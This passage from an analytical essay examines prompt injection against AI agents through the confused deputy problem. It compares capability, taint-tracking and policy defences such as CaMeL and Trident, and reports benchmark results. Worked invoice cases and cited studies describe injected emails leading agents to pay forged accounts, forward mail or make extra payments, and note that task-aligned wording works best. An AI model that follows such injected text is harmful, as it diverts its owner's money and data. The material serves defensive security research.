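Capability theorists have a broader category that includes both problems. *Permity* (Nicol, 2026) proposed new words for permission and authority, and Miller replied that the confused deputy is one of many "excess authority" bugs, in which a participant has more authority than anyone intended. Karp illustrated the difference between permission and authority with a web server. Only the server and its administrator have permission to read a home page's file, but anyone who requests the page sees what is in it. A visitor therefore has the authority to see the contents without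 permission to read the file, because authority in this sense includes what someone can bring about through other programs.

Karp added that this authority changes when the intermediate program changes its behaviour, even if every permission stays the same. An assistant that obeys instructions in email gives every sender some authority over the owner's mail and money, and how much depends on the model. This accurately describes cases B and C without settling whether the assistant is a deputy or a Trojan horse. But the category is so wide that it would also include a fault in the bank's website that let strangers move the owner's money.

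### A formal definition

Informal definitions allow these disputes. Miller wrote in *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (2019) that most formal accounts of access control cannot express the problem. In *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believed was the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks. Miller had written in 2009 that a thesis by Fred Spiessens formalised the problem.

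Their model is a sequence of small programs that share a memory. Each memory cell has an owner, and each program's level of authority determines which cells it may write to. One place in the sequence is empty, and the rest of the sequence is the deputy. The attacker can fill the empty place with any code, which runs with the attacker's low authority.

Let $r$ be a cell that the attacker wants to change. Write $v_r(c)$ for the final value in $r$ when the attacker fills the empty place with code $c$, and $w_r(c)$ for the final value when $c$ runs without the deputy. Considering only runs that finish, the system is free from confused deputy attacks if, for every $c$ and every such $r$,

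$$\forall c' : v_r(c') = v_r(c) \quad \text{or} \quad \exists c'' : w_r(c'') = v_r(c).$$

The first condition holds when the attacker's choice of code does not affect the cell's value, and the second holds when the attacker could have produced the same value without the deputy. An attack occurs when both conditions fail, meaning the attacker influenced the cell and needed the deputy to do it.

A simplified version of Hardy's compiler fails both conditions. The attacker names a protected file as the destination, and the file's new contents depend on the source code the attacker supplied. Capabilities stop this attack because, in the capability version of the model, no program can obtain a write capability that it isn't entitled to use. The attacker therefore can't pass the compiler a write capability for the protected file.

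Now take a deputy that consists of one line:

`if flag then record := 41 else record := 42`

The attacker can write to `flag` but not to `record`. The deputy has held a capability for `record` from the beginning. If the attacker sets `flag` to true, the deputy writes 41 to `record`, and otherwise it writes 42. This is a confused deputy attack because the attacker's choice changes the result, and the attacker could not have written either number without the deputy. Capabilities do not prevent it, because the attacker never hands the deputy a reference to anything.

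Rajani and colleagues call the compiler attack explicit designation, since the attacker supplies the reference. In implicit designation, the deputy already has the reference and the attacker influences what it writes. In another of their examples, a deputy copies a value from a cell the attacker can write to into a cell the attacker can't. They suggest this could represent SQL injection against a protected database, with a web server as the confused deputy. David C recommended the confused deputy over SQL injection as a comparison for prompt injection, but by this definition an SQL injection can be a confused deputy attack.

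They prove that capabilities prevent every such attack if the deputy neither starts with nor finds in memory a capability for something the attacker wants to change but cannot. They admit that this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. An assistant under the same restriction could not hold a capability to pay from its owner's account.

Karp would probably not count the one-line program, because its programmer chose `record` and the attacker designated nothing. Miller and colleagues had claimed only that joining designation to authority rules out "this common type" of confused deputy problem, in which a malicious party designates the resource, and their wording leaves room for other types.

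The disagreement matters for prompt injection because injected text can work like `flag`. It may change what the model does next with permissions the assistant already holds. Under the formal definition, this can be a confused deputy attack that capabilities do not prevent. Under Karp's, it counts only if the text also designates a resource. The analogy is limited because the programmer wrote both branches of the one-line program, whereas an email can describe an action nobody anticipated.

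If the owner's bank balance is treated as a protected cell, cases A and C are both confused deputy attacks, because the attacker's text changes a balance that the attacker could not have changed directly. The definition does not mention the deputy's task, so it makes no difference that only case C adds a task. The theft of mail in case B does not qualify, because the definition covers writing but not reading. The cell that changes to the attacker's benefit is the attacker's own inbox. The attacker could already put any text there, including, by a lucky guess, the owner's mail, so the change does not count as an attack under the definition.

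The basic definition also counts some legitimate influence as an attack. In Rajani and colleagues' version of the compiler story, customers pay for each use and a longer program may cost more, so a customer legitimately affects the billing file without being allowed to write to it. Rajani and colleagues therefore let the programmer mark part of a deputy as "endorsed", meaning that it deliberately acts on someone else's behalf, and exempt that part. Paying a genuine invoice would need an endorsement too, because the supplier sets the amount. If the owner also endorses the account number on each invoice, case A is no longer an attack by this definition. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar result by asking who has the authority to determine a decision.

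### Tracking the attacker's influence

Rajani and colleagues propose provenance tracking for the attacks that capabilities do not prevent. The system labels each value according to the least trusted source that contributed to it. Before writing a value to a cell, it checks whether the value's label is trusted enough for that cell.

Their simpler version tracks only values that programs read and copy. It misses the one-line program because 41 and 42 both come from the deputy's own code. The full version also records when untrusted data decides which branch runs, and it lowers the trust level of every write inside that branch. They prove that this stops all confused deputy attacks in their model, with no restriction on the deputy's code apart from the exemption for endorsed parts.

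| What the deputy does | What the attacker controls | Do capabilities stop the attack? | Does tracking copies stop it? | Does full tracking stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes compiled code to a file the user names | The destination and the source code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copies an untrusted value into a protected cell | The value | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writes 41 or 42 depending on an untrusted flag | Which branch runs | No | No | Yes |

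Full tracking also blocks some harmless programs, and this problem is severe with a language model because anything in the prompt may affect any part of the output. Once the assistant has read an invoice, a cautious system would have to label all the model's later requests as influenced by the supplier and refuse the payment. David C's rule that privileges drop to the author's has the same effect.

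The full version works by enforcing an older and stricter property, information-flow integrity. A program has this property if neither the attacker's actions nor the untrusted contents of memory can affect the protected part. Rajani and colleagues prove that integrity rules out confused deputy attacks, but a program can be free from those attacks without having integrity. Their example again copies an untrusted cell into a protected one, but this time the attacker's code has no point at which to run, so there is no confused deputy attack. The program still lacks integrity because the untrusted cell's starting contents affect the protected cell.

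An email containing an injection may sit in the mailbox for days before the owner asks the assistant to pay anything. If the run begins with the owner's request, the email is part of the starting memory, and even case C is not an attack under the formal definition. If the run begins when the attacker sends the email, the same payment is a confused deputy attack. The result under information-flow integrity doesn't depend on when the run begins, so it seems the better test for an agent that reads stored text.

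## Whether capabilities still protect an agent whose task the attacker has set

Hardy's remedy gave the compiler a separate capability for each file it had to write. The same remedy protects the invoice assistant to different degrees in the three invoice cases.

### The remedy applied to the invoice

To pay this invoice, the assistant has to read the mailbox and make a payment. Suppose the owner gives it only two capabilities, one for each action, and caps the payment at £1,000.

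Case B, the forwarded mail, now fails, because the assistant holds no capability for sending mail.

Case C, the second payment, succeeds because the assistant can pay the supplier and then the attacker, as long as both amounts fit under the cap. The owner could limit the capability to one payment, but the attacker can use the injected text to get paid first, leaving the supplier unpaid.

Case A, the changed account number, is less simple. With capabilities, Hardy's user could not redirect output to BILL because the user had no capability for that file. But the account on a forged invoice is the forger's own, so even if banks issued capabilities for paying into an account, the forger could attach a genuine one to the invoice. The assistant would then hold one valid capability to take money from the owner and another to give it to the forger, and a check on either would find nothing wrong.

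If the owner named the account when handing over the payment capability, the forger gets nothing, whatever number is on the invoice. If the owner let the assistant take the account number from the invoice, the assistant pays the forger. Fixing the account in advance would also stop case C, but not a second payment to the same supplier.

Hardy complained that the compiler could not express its intents, and capabilities gave it a way to do so. In case C, the assistant can already express its intent. It names the payment capability, which is the right one for making a payment, but uses it for the attacker. As Stay points out about Alice's files, a capability does not ensure that its resource is used as intended.

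*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) measured something close to case C in coding agents. In one baseline, the system wrote a policy for each repair task before any agent read hostile text, and the policy removed powers the task didn't need. The attacker's action still took effect in 33 of 75 runs, compared with 47 of 75 when the agents had the user's full authority. The repair required edits to source files, so a policy for the whole task had to allow them, and it allowed injected edits too.

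### CaMeL fixes the plan first

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that tries to keep the attacker's text from affecting the choice of actions at all. CaMeL builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern (2023), which separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. This description follows *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026).

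A privileged model receives the owner's request but none of the mail. From the request alone, it writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

```
invoice = find_latest_invoice("the supplier")
details = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", invoice)
pay(account=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. At the second line, it passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return values, here an account number and an amount. The interpreter tags each of these values with its source and who may read it. It also tracks which values the program derives from which others. Before each tool call, a short Python function called a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

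Fixing the plan in advance blocks task substitution. The program has no line that forwards mail and only one that makes a payment, so the attacks in cases B and C fail whatever the email contains. The quarantined model may follow the attacker's text exactly, but it can change only the values it returns. CaMeL therefore stops the second payment, even though the owner's payment capability allowed it.

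Without the tags, an attacker can still substitute one resource for another. Debenedetti and colleagues illustrate this weakness in the Dual LLM pattern with a request to send Bob a document, where Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes changes the address, and the correct plan sends the document to the wrong person. Case A works the same way. The tags show that `details.account` came from an email, so a policy that allows payments only to trusted accounts blocks the payment, or the system asks the owner to approve it.

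*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a paper with machine-checked proofs, confirms this division of work. It models an agent that drafts and sends a reply to an email and can also access private notes. Without tags, the quarantined model can copy the notes into the reply, and the plan sends them. With tags, the notes are safe however the quarantined model behaves, because the system refuses every call to send. The notes can still leak if the attacker sees the arguments of refused calls, since those may depend on the notes, but not if the attacker sees only which tool the system refused to call.

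How well this works for invoices depends on the policy. One sample rule in Nikolaou and colleagues' paper bars a payment if either the recipient or the amount depends on untrusted data. This blocks payment of forged invoices, but also of every genuine invoice that arrives by email, because the amount is in the email. A looser rule could accept an untrusted amount below a cap but require a trusted account. The paper also extends CaMeL to check the whole program against some kinds of rules before running it, so a plan that is bound to fail at its last step never starts.

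### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

On AgentDojo, the benchmark most of these systems use, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report these results, which come from Debenedetti and colleagues, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

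The loss looks modest, partly because AgentDojo suits a system that plans first. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. In one of the others, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a named file, and the agent can work out from the request alone that it must read the file and send the money. *AgentDyn* introduces 60 tasks that require replanning and in which outside text contains a helpful instruction, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on these tasks.

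*Trident* (November 2026), which proposes a rival design, reports a similar test. Its benchmark, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them some of the plan depends on untrusted content. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but with GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed the task in only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the plan needed. CaMeL also did worse on AgentDojo in these tests than in its original evaluation, completing 46.4% of attacked runs with GPT-4.1 and 50.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

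CaMeL therefore suits tasks whose steps the owner's request already determines, such as paying one invoice, but is much less suited to an assistant that must read the mailbox to find out what needs doing.

### Miller's doubt about the guarantee

CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", uses the word "capabilities" differently from Hardy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of agents, quotes CaMeL's definition of them as "tags assigned to each individual value that describe control and data-flow relationships". The tag on an account number records where the number came from, so that the system can check a payment against a policy. It does not give its holder the power to pay into the account, as a capability in Hardy's sense would.

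Miller noticed this soon after CaMeL appeared. In *Capabilities and prompt injection*, a cap-talk thread that Karp started in 2025, Miller responded to a sentence in Willison's summary and wrote that the tags "don't even sound vaguely like ocaps", meaning object capabilities. Miller had coined that term because people already used "capability" for too many things. CaMeL's mechanism sounded to Miller like taint tracking, which follows untrusted data through a program. Miller said the comment was not a criticism of the paper and thought taint tracking could be very valuable against prompt injection, but doubted that it could offer the hard guarantees claimed for it.

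Miller reasons that taint tracking probably works well if the model writing the program is merely fallible and occasionally writes exploitable code. But a fallible model could, with some tiny probability, write anything a malicious one would. A guarantee would therefore have to cover malicious code too, which requires something like full information-flow control. Programs that passed this check would be safe, but it would also reject much correct code unless someone trained the model to write code that passes.

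Miller called the comment a "brief cursory reaction", and it does not mention that CaMeL's privileged model never sees the attacker's text. This favours CaMeL, because the attacker cannot ask that model for a malicious program. The model would have to write one unprompted for the worst case Miller describes to occur.

The doubt is stronger when an honest plan contains a branch. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to pay a supplier a fixed amount, at a trusted account, if the latest email says the bill is overdue. Anyone who can forge that email can then decide whether the payment happens. Tags that follow only copied values miss this influence, as they missed the flag in Rajani and colleagues' one-line program. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's creators demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in their own system, one through an indirect dependency and the other through an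 error that the attacker could trigger.

*The LLMbda Calculus* shows that a stronger guarantee is possible in a formal model. It represents a CaMeL-style planner in a small programming language and relies on a noninterference theorem, which establishes that untrusted input cannot affect what should be independent of it. In its example, an injected prompt cannot change a message's subject or body, and the recipient's address, which came from an untrusted email, keeps its untrusted label. The theorem doesn't remove the burden that Miller predicted, because somebody must still permit calls that legitimately depend on untrusted data. CaMeL's 574 refusals on ReplanInject suggest how often that happens.

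### Who decides what the task permits

Several other designs from 2026 let the agent read, change its plan and propose actions as it goes, but they check each action before it takes effect. They differ mainly in who decides what the task permits.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system in which the files, destinations and approvals that the user selects set the outer limit on what an agent may do. A model drafts a short-lived permission for each action within that limit, and ordinary code checks the draft. Each field of the permission has one permitted source. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open an issue in a named code repository, but hidden text in a PDF names a different repository. The code rejects that repository because only the user's request may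 fill that field. The PDF may still supply the text of the issue.

The same rule would stop case A and the payment to the attacker in case C, since an account number from an email could not fill the destination field. The owner would have to select the supplier's account before the assistant could pay even a genuine invoice.

In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), the application's developer writes the policy in advance. With each tool call, the model must declare an intent from a short list, such as paying a bill, and a successful request returns a short-lived signed token. The sample banking policy makes each token good for one payment within 30 seconds and requires the agent to have permission to check the balance first.

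Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao treat the declared intent as untrusted. A misled assistant in case C could accurately declare that it was sending a payment, and the declaration only ties a token to one of the purposes the policy permits. The protection in their banking policy comes from checking where the recipient came from. The system refuses a recipient that appears only in untrusted content and accepts one that also appears in a trusted place, such as the user's request.

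In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) describes ZTAC, a system that leaves authorisation to an operator's policy and has a person review sensitive requests. Commey assumes that the attacker already has complete control of the coding agent. The agent attaches a stated purpose to every request, which the reviewer can see, but ZTAC never uses it for authorisation.

Commey is mainly concerned that a name may lead to a different object from the one somebody approved. Six coding assistants wrote to what looked like a project file but was a link to a file elsewhere in the user's home directory, and their approval prompts showed only the link's name. ZTAC finds the real file before deciding whether to allow the action, and ties any approval to that file for a single use. Commey found the same flaw in an early version of ZTAC. A reviewer could approve reading a harmless certificate, and the agent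 could then point the certificate's name at a file of passwords and reuse the approval. The payment equivalent would be an approval to pay "the supplier" that stayed valid after somebody changed the account behind that name.

In Bouras and colleagues' own system, CapScope, a model sees the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and sets it as the upper limit on permissions before any agent reads the project. CapScope then divides the permissions among several agents, so that the agent that runs tests cannot edit source files and a different agent has permission to edit them.

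This division improves on a single policy for the whole task. In one of their examples, the test output contains a fake notice with instructions to replace a signing key. The agent that reads the notice can run tests but cannot write the key. The invoice assistant could be split similarly into an agent that reads mail and one that pays. The reading agent could not make the second payment in case C. But the paying agent still needs an account number, and if the reading agent supplies it, the attack in case A still works.

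| Design | Who sets the limit | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntentCap, Zheng and colleagues | The user, through explicit selections | 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from four benchmarks | None | 2,554 of 2,556 applicable checks passed |
| AGENTCAP, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | The developer, in a written policy | AgentDojo with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 | 5.09% and 0%, down from 45.63% and 33.23% | Completion without attacks fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points |
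| ZTAC, Commey | The operator's policy and a human reviewer | 74 scripted attacks | 2, with 14 more held for review | 43 of 46 single operations and 4 of 7 workflows completed |
| CapScope, Bouras and colleagues | A model's proposal, which the system checks and freezes | Five small repair tasks, 75 runs per condition | 3 of 75, against 33 to 47 for three baselines | 68 of 75 repairs, against 68 to 72 |

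The tests measured different things, so their results can't be used to rank the systems. Commey scripted the attacks without a model, so the figures show how well ZTAC enforces its rules once an agent is misbehaving. Both successful attacks sent a secret, in disguised form, to an address the policy allowed. Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded events and left live attacks, including ones designed to defeat IntentCap, for future work.

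The other two tests used live models. In 34 of CapScope's 75 runs, the model proposed the attacker's action, so the low success rate came from the permission checks, not the model's resistance. The runs averaged 316 seconds, compared with 145 with no restrictions. With AGENTCAP, some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o used arguments that the policy did not protect. In others, the attacker's value arrived through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. Somebody has to anticipate those fields for every tool, and the model cannot fill the gaps safely.

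Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a value's source matters. When they merged all four kinds of source (the user, the workflow instructions, the tool descriptions and the data that tools return) into one trusted category, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused.

### Permissions the attacker can influence

If an agent derives its own permissions from text that an attacker can influence, the protection is circular. The same paragraph that leads the agent to try to pay the attacker can also lead it to conclude that the task requires the payment. A strict check afterwards doesn't help, because the agent's permissions now allow the payment.

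Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) proposes that agents request capabilities for each task and state a purpose. The server would grant only what its own offer, the agent's request and the applicable policy all allow. In Semgrep's example, an agent requests permission to read some quarterly reports, opens one, and finds an instruction to delete every file. The server refuses the deletion because the agent asked only to read. But the agent made that request before it had read anything hostile. After reading the instruction, it could make another request with a plausible purpose, and only the policy or a person who examined the purpose could block it.

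*Trident* tested Progent, in which a model writes a policy from the user's request and updates it as tool results arrive. Some of the injected texts asked directly for a policy update that would allow the attacker's action. When the testers approved every update, attacks succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of attacked runs on ReplanInject, depending on the model. In 5.8% to 11.9%, they succeeded without any approval request that showed the attacker's action, so even a perfectly attentive user would have missed them.

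Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, got a more favourable result. They tried to fool Progent's policy updates with text that presented the attacker's action as a harmless step somebody had already authorised. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for an ordinary attack on Progent and 25.8% for one on an undefended agent. They suspect the politer wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. However, they tested only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one form of the attack. *Trident* used four models, all more capable, and tasks that required the agent to read the content, so its results are probably a better guide to the risk.

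CapScope avoids most of the circularity by freezing its ceiling early, but it leaves attackers two openings. First, the model that proposes the ceiling reads file names, and whoever adds a file to a project chooses its name. Bouras and colleagues did not test attacks through file names. Second, the agent that hands out work chooses which permissions to request for each helper, and by then it may have read hostile text. It cannot exceed the ceiling, but it can give a permitted power to the wrong helper. All three attacks that succeeded against CapScope came through AGENTS.md, a project file of instructions that the agent loads automatically.

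*Trident* closes these openings by dividing the work among three models. The first plans but never reads raw untrusted text. The second reads that text but has no permissions. The third writes the policy before the system opens the email, using the user's request, an administrator's standing rules and the tool descriptions. If the planner later proposes something the policy doesn't cover, the system asks the user, never the policy-writing model.

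*Trident* uses templates, which are rules with a blank to fill in, for details that arrive only with the email. In its main example, a user asks the agent to take care of a caterer's email, which includes an invoice. The administrator's template permits one payment of up to \$5,000 to an account $\theta$, provided that $\theta$ comes from a vendor record on file. The email can affect which of three vendors the agent looks up, but the account comes from the vendor's record, so new bank details announced in the email have no effect.

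For the invoice assistant, the template would stop all three attacks if the supplier was on file. Case A fails because the forged number is not in the supplier's record, case B because the template does not permit forwarding, and case C because the rule allows neither a payment to the attacker nor a second payment. A supplier could still inflate the amount up to the cap, because what the owner owes is not in any trusted record. The assistant also could not pay a new supplier until somebody with authority over the records added that supplier. ScopeGate similarly required a list of verified accounts.

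### When the user says "do what this email asks"

People often want an assistant to take tasks from what it reads. Willison opened his proposal for the Dual LLM pattern with a request to update a to-do list with action items from Julia's latest email. The owner of the invoice assistant might go further and tell it to follow any instructions in that email. The owner would then have authorized it to take its task from untrusted text, so an instruction in the email would no longer be a sign of an attack.

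*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes that, in such cases, what an agent reads may fill in the details of authority the user has already granted but may not create new authority. If the user has authorised one payment to a known supplier, an email can determine when the agent makes it but cannot give the agent permission to forward mail. This rule works when the user has granted something definite, which the instruction "do what this email asks" hardly does.

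*Trident* distinguishes requests by how much they leave to the content the agent reads. At one extreme, the user names every action, such as telling Jane that the user will be 15 minutes late. In between, the user might ask for help with the tasks in Jane's email about a weekend buffet, which limits the sender and the subject but not the actions. At the other extreme, the user says "Do what Jane's email says." For this last kind of request, *Trident* concludes that no policy can always separate what the user intended from what an attacker wants. An attacker's sentence in the email looks like every other sentence the user asked the agent to follow.

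For the middle kind, *Trident* tries to measure and limit how much the email can affect the plan. The planner may ask the reading model only questions with a fixed set of possible answers. An answer with $n$ possible values costs $\log_2 n$ bits from a budget $\beta$. Whether the email contains an invoice costs one bit, and which of three vendors sent it costs about 1.58. Free text, such as the wording of a reply, stays sealed, so the planner can pass it on without reading it. A second budget, $\sigma$, covers what the planner learns when a call succeeds or fails. If everything the attacker does not control stays the same, the attacker can produce at most

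$$2^{\beta+\sigma}$$

different sequences of visible actions. With only the two questions above and no feedback, that makes six, one for each combination of answers.

The median ReplanInject run used between 19 and 26 bits of the first budget, depending on the model, and between 5 and 10 of the second. The bound grows quickly with the number of bits, and even 24 bits allows nearly 17 million sequences. An attacker needs only one that contains a harmful action the policy permits. The testers set the budgets so high that they never took effect, and *Trident* attributes its results to sealed text, the policy and human approval.

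*Trident* did better than CaMeL on the same tasks. Across four models, it completed 54.2% to 74.2% of attacked runs and asked for approval about once per run. When the testers approved every request, at most 4.8% of attacks succeeded on any model. When a simulated user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, none succeeded. Most of the attacks that succeeded under blanket approval came from tasks in which the content decided which actions to take. On the 18 such tasks that still placed some limit on the content, *Trident* completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs.

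In ReplanInject's three tasks where the content determines everything the agent does, attacks succeeded between 13.9% and 27.8% of the time when every request was approved. This was the highest rate of any group of tasks, though the figures are rough because there were only three. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks in which untrusted content must drive an action "the deepest open problem" for this kind of defence. The usual answer is to ask the user for approval, but users may tire of approving requests, and an attacker can try to persuade them too.

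An owner can reduce the problem by being more specific. If the owner asks the agent to do what Julia's email says about the office party, and to pay only suppliers on file, a policy can enforce those limits. Permissions still can't settle every decision. In *Trident*'s example, the caterer might ask for a second payment to cover a small damage fee. The account is on file and the amount is under the cap, so the system shows the exact payment to the user, who has to know whether anything was damaged.

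## What attackers gain by setting the task: experiments and reported cases

An attacker who can set an agent's task can in principle do everything that an attacker who controls only a name can do. Text that orders the invoice assistant to pay a different account can have the same effect as a forged account number, and it could also order the assistant to forward mail or make further payments. But an agent may refuse an unexpected task and still copy a wrong account number. The attacker's gain therefore depends on both how often an attack works and what a success is worth, and most experiments measure only how often it works.

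### Using a resource without handing it over

Hardy's user had no permission to write to BILL but got the compiler to do it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Access*, study the same situation with agents and call it resource hijacking. For example, an agent might refuse to give a stranger the key to a paid computing service but still use the key to run the stranger's job.

The benchmark ResourceHijackBench has 300 scenarios, each with three attack prompts. The targeted resources range from processors and spending quotas to private documents and the reputation of an official account. A language model generated the scenarios within six fixed categories. Each case ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a simulated environment that recorded the agent's tool calls. Saying it had done the attacker's task was not enough for an agent to count as hijacked. Fixed rules decided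 most outcomes, and a language model judged the rest.

For the main comparison, Zeng and colleagues paired each request to use a resource with a request to hand over the resource or the means of controlling it. The resource, the attacker's goal, the tools and the environment were the same for both requests in a pair.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded when asking for the resource | Attacks that succeeded when asking the agent to use it |
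|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.6% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.4% | 82.8% |

The gap appears in every category on every model. Requests to hand over private knowledge succeeded most often, at 12% to 21%, perhaps because giving someone a document is hard to tell apart from using it on their behalf.

A model can be hijacked less often without being more careful. On GPT-5.5, about half of the failed hijackings ended in a refusal or some other response to a safety concern. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, fewer than 5% did, and in 83% of the failures the model never used the resource.

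These results show that protecting a credential does little to prevent misuse of the access it grants. They are weaker evidence on whether it matters that an attacker supplies a task rather than a name, because both versions of each request set the agent a task. They also provide little evidence about injected content, because each run consisted of a single user turn. The attacker therefore acted as the user, like the person who ran the compiler in Hardy's example. One of the benchmark's three attack settings, "persistent-context", may come closer to planted text, but Zeng and colleagues give no separate results for it.

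The person who writes to an OpenClaw agent is normally its owner, and the unprotected agent received no separate information about who was asking. Some of the 70% to 90% may therefore reflect ordinary obedience to someone who appeared entitled to give the agent instructions.

Zeng and colleagues supply the missing information with a defence called ResGate. A small model reads the initial request and extracts the type of resource and the requested action. Ordinary code then checks these and the requester's identity against a fixed list. ResGate takes the identity from the login session and ignores any claim of permission in the request. It reduced the attack success rate on OpenClaw from 84.1% to 23.6%, while the agent completed 89.3% of authorised tasks, compared with 90.4% without it. The best of three existing defences let 55.1% of attacks succeed and reduced completion of authorised tasks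 to 65.4%.

The test policy authorised nobody on the attack side and let anonymous requesters only check a resource's status. The attacks that got through must therefore be ones in which the small model failed to detect a valuable resource or misclassified the request as a status check. This happened mostly with private knowledge, where 58.7% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 6.0% for identity and reputation. The testers took the 750 attacks that had succeeded earlier and counted each one that ResGate let through as a success, without rerunning the attacks with ResGate in place.

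ResGate would not protect the owner of the invoice assistant. It checks only the first request, which it would approve because the request comes from the owner, who is allowed to make payments. It would never check the email that causes the trouble.

### Injections that fit the user's task

Mellafe Zuvic's audit found that agent frameworks run a model's tool calls without checking the values in them. Mellafe Zuvic also summarises a companion benchmark that, unlike the audit, tests injected text. The benchmark compares two ways of asking for the same unauthorised action. A crude injection is a bare command to take the action, while a task-aligned one presents the action as a step needed to finish the user's task. For the invoice assistant, the crude version would be an order to send money to a stranger, and the task-aligned version would be a claim that the supplier's payment details need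 updating first.

An attack counts as successful if the model attempts the unauthorised call. The tests ran in a sandbox, so the figures measure attempts and not losses.

| Model | Crude injection | Task-aligned injection |
|---|---|---|
| glm-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 0% | 57.1% |
| mistral-large | 2.7% | 45.9% |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 32.0% | 52.0% |
| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 24.0% | 4.0% |

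For the first three models, the increase is far too large to be chance. For Latam-GPT, a version of Llama 3.1 70B, the increase in English could be chance once the benchmark adjusts for the model's ability to carry out the task at all, but the fall in Spanish probably is not. Training in Spanish might have made the model more resistant. Mellafe Zuvic also notes that the test may have distorted the result by using a compressed copy of the model and making it write tool calls as plain text. The Spanish average is a poor guide to particular attacks, since the same model attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials of one Spanish payment scenario.

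In a separate run of task-aligned attacks on 27 models, the mean success rate was 18.9% for 15 flagship models and 60.3% for 12 cheaper ones. Individual models ranged from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which never attempted the unauthorised action, to gpt-4o-mini, which always did. Mellafe Zuvic infers that businesses may prefer the cheaper models for high-volume work, but this is not evidence of what any particular company runs. All the paired scenarios come from one author and involve a single turn, so the effect could be larger or smaller with a different set.

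*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) also reports that injections succeeded more often when small wording changes matched them to the user's task. Attacks became 5.6 times as successful on GoCalendar and 2.5 times as successful on DashDish, both imitation websites. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked the attacker's link or button once, whatever it did afterwards.

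*INFUSE* (2026) offers a possible reason. In the runs its testers examined, GPT-5 often treated injected instructions in files and tool results as prerequisites for the user's task, and carried them out alongside it. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of all attacked runs, whether or not the attack succeeded. None of the models tested had a refusal rate above 1%.

Attacks of this sort are hard to classify as either resource substitution or task substitution. They make the agent do something its user did not ask for, which is task substitution. But as far as its output shows, the agent may still be pursuing the user's goal, and the attacker has only supplied a false account of what that goal requires. In a replica of a WhatsApp payment agent, Mellafe Zuvic used text that resembled a routine finance update. Two cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air, each attempted the unauthorised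 payout in all ten trials. Updating payment details is a separate action, so this looks like an added task, but it has the same effect as a forged account number on an invoice, which is resource substitution.

Some effective injections replace the user's task instead of extending it. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) studied attacks that imitate the markers a chat system uses to separate speakers' turns. In at least 97.5% of the successful attacks, the model called only the attacker's tool and dropped the call that the user's task needed. The model may process the injected text as a new request, which would explain why it doesn't return to the old one. An owner is more likely to notice this kind of attack because the original task, such as paying an invoice, is left undone.

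### Changing one value or setting a new task

The most useful experiment for comparing the two kinds of substitution would hold the agent's permissions and the attacker's goal fixed, then test whether the attacker succeeds more often by changing a value in the user's task or by setting a new task. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, but Gong and colleagues come close.

Near-correct results were easier to induce on the language tasks. The researchers also tested seven models as agents on the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks. For each model, they changed only the attacker's instruction and kept the user's task, the tools and the position of the injected text the same. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a recurring payment of 50 to start on 1 April. One attack tells the agent to change the user's password, which is a new task. Another tells it to start the payment on 2 April,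 and a third tells it to raise the amount to 51.

The attacker had three attempts at each position, and one success was enough. The ranges below cover all seven models.

| What the injected text asks for | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| A new task | 1.5% to 5.9% | 0% to 6.3% |
| An incorrect version of the agent's next step | 7.5% to 32.4% | 16.5% to 43.4% |
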